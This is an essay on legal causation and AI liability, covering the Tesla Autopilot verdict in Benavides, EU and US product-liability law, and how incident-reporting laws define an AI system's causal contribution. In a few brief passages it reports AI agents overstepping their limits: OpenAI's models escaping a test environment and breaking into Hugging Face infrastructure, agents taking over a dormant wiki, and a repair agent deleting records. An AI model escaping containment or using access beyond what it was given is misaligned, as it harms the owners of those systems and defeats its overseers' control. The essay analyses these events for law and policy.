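In a Florida case, Tesla's main defence was also that the human driver was at fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

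In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury set damages at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

Florida has largely replaced joint and several liability with several liability in negligence cases. Tesla therefore owed 33% of the $129 million, or about $42.6 million, and punitive damages brought its total to $243 million. Under joint and several liability, it could have owed the whole $129 million. Marquette University Law School explains that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled a separate case. His share came to about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. The punitive damages would more than make up for any of his share that went unpaid, but only if they survive the appeal.

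Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. His admission implies that he was a but-for cause, but not that he was the only one. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, should have done more to make him watch the road, and should have braked for the parked vehicle. If any of those changes would have prevented the crash, Tesla's design was a but-for cause too. Tesla called the expert evidence on this speculation, and said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

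Tesla's 33% share also matters for the punitive damages, which Tesla says Florida law limits to three times the compensatory damages. If the limit is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it is $387 million, and the $200 million award falls within it. Tesla argues that the limit should be based only on its own share, which would reduce it to about $128 million.

The case is now on appeal to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber objects to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

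Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were driving the car. If McGee had been the one injured and a jury had still assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to him, he would have recovered no damages from Tesla in most states.

### Rules against blaming someone else

Tesla could blame a human driver. The developer of a more autonomous system might prefer to blame the system itself, but California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, bars that defence. This affects the division of damages as well as liability. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants often rated an AI system as more of a cause than its user. If a jury could assign the system 50% of the responsibility, a severally liable developer would pay less and nobody would pay the difference.

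English non-delegable duties, like the hospital's in Case B, stop an organisation from avoiding liability by blaming its supplier. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin cite *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), where the Supreme Court set out when such duties exist. These duties are rare and arise mainly in places such as schools, prisons and care homes. On this summary of the rule, the organisation is liable for its contractor's negligence, so the duty would not cover harm from an AI tool that fails even though its developer took every reasonable precaution.

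Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable to the victim for all of it. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw, also contributed. The 1985 directive already had a similar rule about third parties. Courts can still reduce the damages if the victim was also at fault.

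The presumptions about causation are new. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. A court can also presume causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

In Case B, the family could sue the triage agent's developer and argue that death is a typical result of sending a very sick patient to the back of the queue. The developer would reply that two thirds of such patients would have died anyway, which might rebut the presumption. The presumption therefore helps families most when nobody has measured the two risks, because the developer then has no such figure to offer and the uncertainty counts against it.

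The directive would not help the company in Case A, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. It also does not define causation, so when causes are redundant, national courts would still have to choose between the but-for test and something like the NESS test.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. A directive doesn't by itself give one private party rights against another, so victims in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

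In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments and legislators failed to agree. The directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In Case B, a court could have presumed that the hospital's failure to test its agent led to the wrong ranking, but the family's difficulty is proving that the ranking caused the death.

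### Who should bear an insolvent party's share

The main argument for full liability is that somebody has to bear the loss when one wrongdoer can't pay. In the crane example, it seems fairer for that to be the developer, whose carelessness was necessary for the injury, than an innocent passer-by.

In its motion, Tesla takes the opposing view that carmakers "do not insure the world" against reckless drivers. A developer that is 10% responsible but must pay all the damages is in effect insuring the other 90%. This also gives claimants a reason to look for some small fault in the richest company involved, which may respond by withdrawing useful products or raising prices for careful customers.

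This objection is weaker when the developer chose to do business with the insolvent party. A developer can require deployers to carry insurance, charge risky ones more, or refuse to supply them, but a passer-by can do none of these things. If developers are liable only for their own shares, they can profit from supplying companies that will never be able to pay for the harm they do.

The objection has more force in Case C, where the operator of the agent's plant has no control over the other two plants and may never have dealt with their owners. A developer whose model anyone can download is in a similar position after releasing it. Limiting these parties to their own shares is easier to justify, though the victim still bears the shortfall.

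### Fault or causal contribution

In *Benavides*, the jury's findings imply that the crash required both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design. A purely causal measure such as the Shapley value would assign half the responsibility to each. The jury assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla, so its division reflects its view of how badly each behaved.

Fault seems the right basis for dividing an indivisible harm. When every contribution was necessary, causation gives no reason to charge one party more than another, but a driver who looks away from the road at 62 mph and a company that could have monitored him better obviously differ in fault. Fault is a poor basis, though, for deciding which losses to divide in the first place. However reckless the repair in Case A was, the agent's developer should not pay for the 900 records that the employee had already deleted.

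Percentages of fault are also easy to influence. Under several liability, each defendant gains by persuading the jury to blame someone else, including someone who isn't a party to the case, such as McGee in the case against Tesla. Under joint and several liability, blaming another wrongdoer doesn't reduce what the defendant owes the victim, so a mistaken percentage affects only how the defendants split the payment among themselves.

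Strict liability creates a different problem, because there may be no fault to compare. Suppose two manufacturers each supplied a defective component for the same robot, and neither was careless. One pays the victim in full and seeks a contribution from the other. A court could split the bill equally. A contract between the manufacturers could instead use a causal formula like the one Aryan and colleagues propose, which assigns the larger share to the component that departed further from its specification.

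## How large a contribution triggers a duty to report

Companies often have to tell a regulator about an incident long before a court divides the liability for it, and sometimes before anyone knows the cause. A reporting law therefore has to specify how strong the connection between an AI system and a harm must be to require a report. Current and forthcoming laws word this requirement quite differently.

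### "Directly or indirectly" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (roughly, their developers) to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

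The provider doesn't have to be sure of the cause. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires it to report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it "suspects" a causal relationship, and within 10 days.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, explains these words using a version of the but-for test, in which a malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. A parenthesis adds that it is enough if the harm was "reasonably likely", or "more probable", not to have occurred without the malfunction. Those are different standards, and it is unclear from the draft which one applies.

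The link can also be indirect. In the draft's main example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers harm. The physician's decision doesn't remove the duty to report. But the draft excludes incidents due to unexpected user errors, and this exclusion might cover a physician who opened the wrong patient's file.

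The example is an odd choice, because software that reads scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The provider would instead report the injury under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also covers incidents that "might have led" to a death or serious injury.

The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including the duty to report incidents. According to Latvijas Banka, this duty will apply from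 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as machinery.

Some pages, including the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, still give 2 August 2026 as the start date. The difference matters little. In a presentation on the proposed postponement, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that some duties might formally apply earlier but would have no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

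Article 55 already separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

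### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover developers of the most advanced models. Since New York amended its act in March 2026, both laws have used the concept of catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If such a risk leads to harm, the developer must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

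Neither act defines "materially". The English material contribution rule might cover a redundant contribution, but California's "substantial factor" test normally doesn't. A California judge who interpreted "materially contribute" the same way as "substantial factor" would bring back the but-for test, even though the legislature chose different words.

Both acts exclude risks from information that people can already get elsewhere. California's exclusion applies only if the information is available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. This settles what a model's contribution is compared against, which uplift trials often leave open. A developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a competitor's chatbot that would have supplied them. Companies therefore can't escape the duty by pointing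 to each other's models.

The exclusion leaves a gap when a model helps someone mostly by finding, ordering and explaining facts that are all public. A developer could argue that none of this help counts. Whether it does depends on how strictly a regulator reads "substantially similar form".

SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, for reasons unrelated to causation. It further excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". Since the definition already requires a material contribution, this second exclusion seems to add only emphasis. It may reassure developers whose models run inside larger systems, like the triage agent in a hospital's network.

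California also requires a report when a developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury". A single injury is enough. Read literally, though, the loss of control must cause the harm, whereas a developer has to report a catastrophe it only contributed to.

An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, covered critical harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's activities. To enable something usually means to make it possible, or at least easier, which an unneeded contribution doesn't do. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted only if they had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to do so. "Substantially" has no numerical threshold, and neither does David Lewis's "much less".

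That version also required developers to report some incidents in which nobody had been harmed. A theft of the model, or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. For these incidents, the developer would have had to assess what might happen next rather than what the model had already caused.

### Rules that don't require a causal finding

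American car regulators mostly don't make the duty to report depend on what caused a crash. Under the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes, including those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. If a speeding driver hits a stationary driverless taxi from behind and dies, the taxi's operator has to report the crash, even though its software worked correctly.

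A car that touched nothing also counts as involved in a crash if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's collision. "Contribute" is a causal word, but an allegation is enough under the order, so the company can't refuse to report on the ground that the allegation is false.

The Cruise collision in San Francisco shows the advantage of this approach. Cruise had to report it even though the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, and could not wait until someone decided which car had caused which injury. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its reports had left out that its car dragged the pedestrian.

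Public databases can set an even lower threshold because an entry doesn't require anyone to pay or defend anything. The AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news stories, accepts alleged harms and near-harms "where an AI system is implicated". The deleted season of the Swedish reality show would qualify on the allegation alone. By contrast, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose work the Commission tries to follow, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm, and calls a potentially harmful event a hazard.

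### The three cases under each rule

Most of these rules, applied literally, would not cover any of the three cases. An ordinary company's database repair agent isn't a high-risk system in the EU. The harm in Cases A, B and C is far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and none of the cases involves a car. Only the incident database could include all three as they stand. The table compares the rules' causal wording, so it assumes that each case is within the rule's scope and that the harm is serious enough.

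| Rule | Case A: 50 more records deleted | Case B: risk of death up from 30% to 45% | Case C: one unit of waste out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the draft guidance | Report | Report if suspicion is enough; doubtful under the but-for test | No report, unless the extra unit changed how the fish died |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Report | Unclear | Report if "materially" means more than negligibly; otherwise doubtful |
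| Earlier RAISE wording | Report | Probably report | Probably no report |
| A rule like the Standing General Order | Report | Report | Report |
| AI Incident Database | Include | Include | Include |

The agent in Case A plainly caused the loss of the 50 records, so the only question is whether the loss is serious. The Commission's draft suggests that damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious. If every record cost the same, the agent destroyed exactly 5% of the original 1,000, which doesn't exceed the threshold, but 50% of the 100 that were left when it started. The draft doesn't settle which figure to use.

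In Case B, the chance that the delay caused the death is one in three. That falls short of the guidance's "more probable" standard, but it is surely a reason to suspect a causal relationship, which is all Article 73 requires for deaths. Only the article is law, so the better reading is that the provider must report. If the triage agent is a medical device, the report would go through the medical device system instead.

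The rules differ most sharply over Case C. The but-for test counts none of the plants as a cause, so if an AI agent ran each one, the three providers could each truthfully conclude that they had nothing to report. Adding the phrase "in its concrete form" changes this result only if the third unit changed the details of the harm, for example by killing the fish an hour sooner. A regulator who wants reports of such cases needs a rule based on contribution or involvement.

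### Why a report might need less evidence than a payment

The 50% threshold in civil cases makes sense if wrongly ordering a payment is as bad as wrongly refusing one. An unnecessary report and a missed one aren't equally costly. Suppose a report costs £1,000 to write and read, and learning of a real fault early saves £100,000. A report is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the AI system was responsible is above 1%.

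The stronger argument is that some faults are visible only across many incidents. One aim of the EU's rules, according to the Commission's draft, is to help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns" early. Suppose 100 hospitals use the triage agent from Case B, and it wrongly delays treatment for 20 patients a year at each. About nine of those 20 die, compared with about six if they had been treated promptly. Even with prompt treatment, a hospital would see nine or more deaths among 20 such patients in about 11% of years, so no single hospital has much reason for alarm. Across all 100 hospitals, there are about 900 deaths instead of 600, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

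If the law required reports only when the agent had probably caused the death, nobody would have to report any of the 900 deaths, because the probability that the agent caused any given one is one in three. The 300 extra deaths would be missing from the regulator's records for the same reason that the families receive no damages.

But the regulator couldn't see the pattern from 900 reports alone. It would also need to know that 2,000 patients were delayed and that 30% of them would have died anyway. The Standing General Order has a similar weakness, because it requires companies to report crashes but not how many miles their cars drove. A low threshold is much more useful if providers also have to supply figures on use.

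Early reports also protect evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft counts changes to log files among such alterations. Tools such as Audita depend on those logs, and a provider that could wait to report until it was sure of the cause might overwrite them first.

### Too many reports, and reports that look like confessions

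The Commission's draft also contains the main argument against a low threshold. Limiting the duty to serious incidents performs "an important filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action from them. Such over-reporting is a real danger with chatbots. A car crash is a distinct event, and few crashes happen within 30 seconds of an automated system being in use. By contrast, if a chatbot has 100 million users and 0.5% of them die each year, about 1,400 users die every day. A rule that required a report whenever a user died soon after consulting the chatbot would make the few relevant deaths hard to find.

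That is a good reason to require some sign of a connection, such as a conversation about the symptoms that killed the user, but a weaker reason to require probable causation. A regulator can also limit reports by requiring more severe harm, which doesn't hide patterns of serious harm the way a causal threshold does. But SB 53 shows that a severity threshold can go too far. The medical agent that adds 40 deaths over 2 million consultations falls short of the law's 50 deaths, and even 4,000 added deaths wouldn't qualify, because they wouldn't arise from a single incident.

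Another solution is to separate recording from reporting. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies to consider near misses when they assess risks, but to report only serious incidents. Authorities can also sort the reports they receive. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international coordination, so a report to one country's regulator need not alarm regulators everywhere else.

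Companies also worry that a report will look like an admission. If a provider reports a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, a claimant's lawyer may want to use that statement as evidence before a jury. The code of practice tries to address this by stating that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission takes the same position in its reporting template for these models. These statements may reassure companies, but they don't bind an American court deciding whether jurors can see the report.

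OpenAI's recent conduct is mixed evidence on how much this fear matters. The company filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition. But it filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, which adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026) observes that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

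A reporting rule that doesn't mention causation reduces the problem of admissions, because a company that reports a crash under the Standing General Order states only what happened and that its system was in use. Similarly, in American suits for damages over transport accidents, claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause, but they can use the facts that its investigators recorded. For the family in Case B, the useful facts would be when the patient arrived, where the agent placed them in the queue, and how long they waited.
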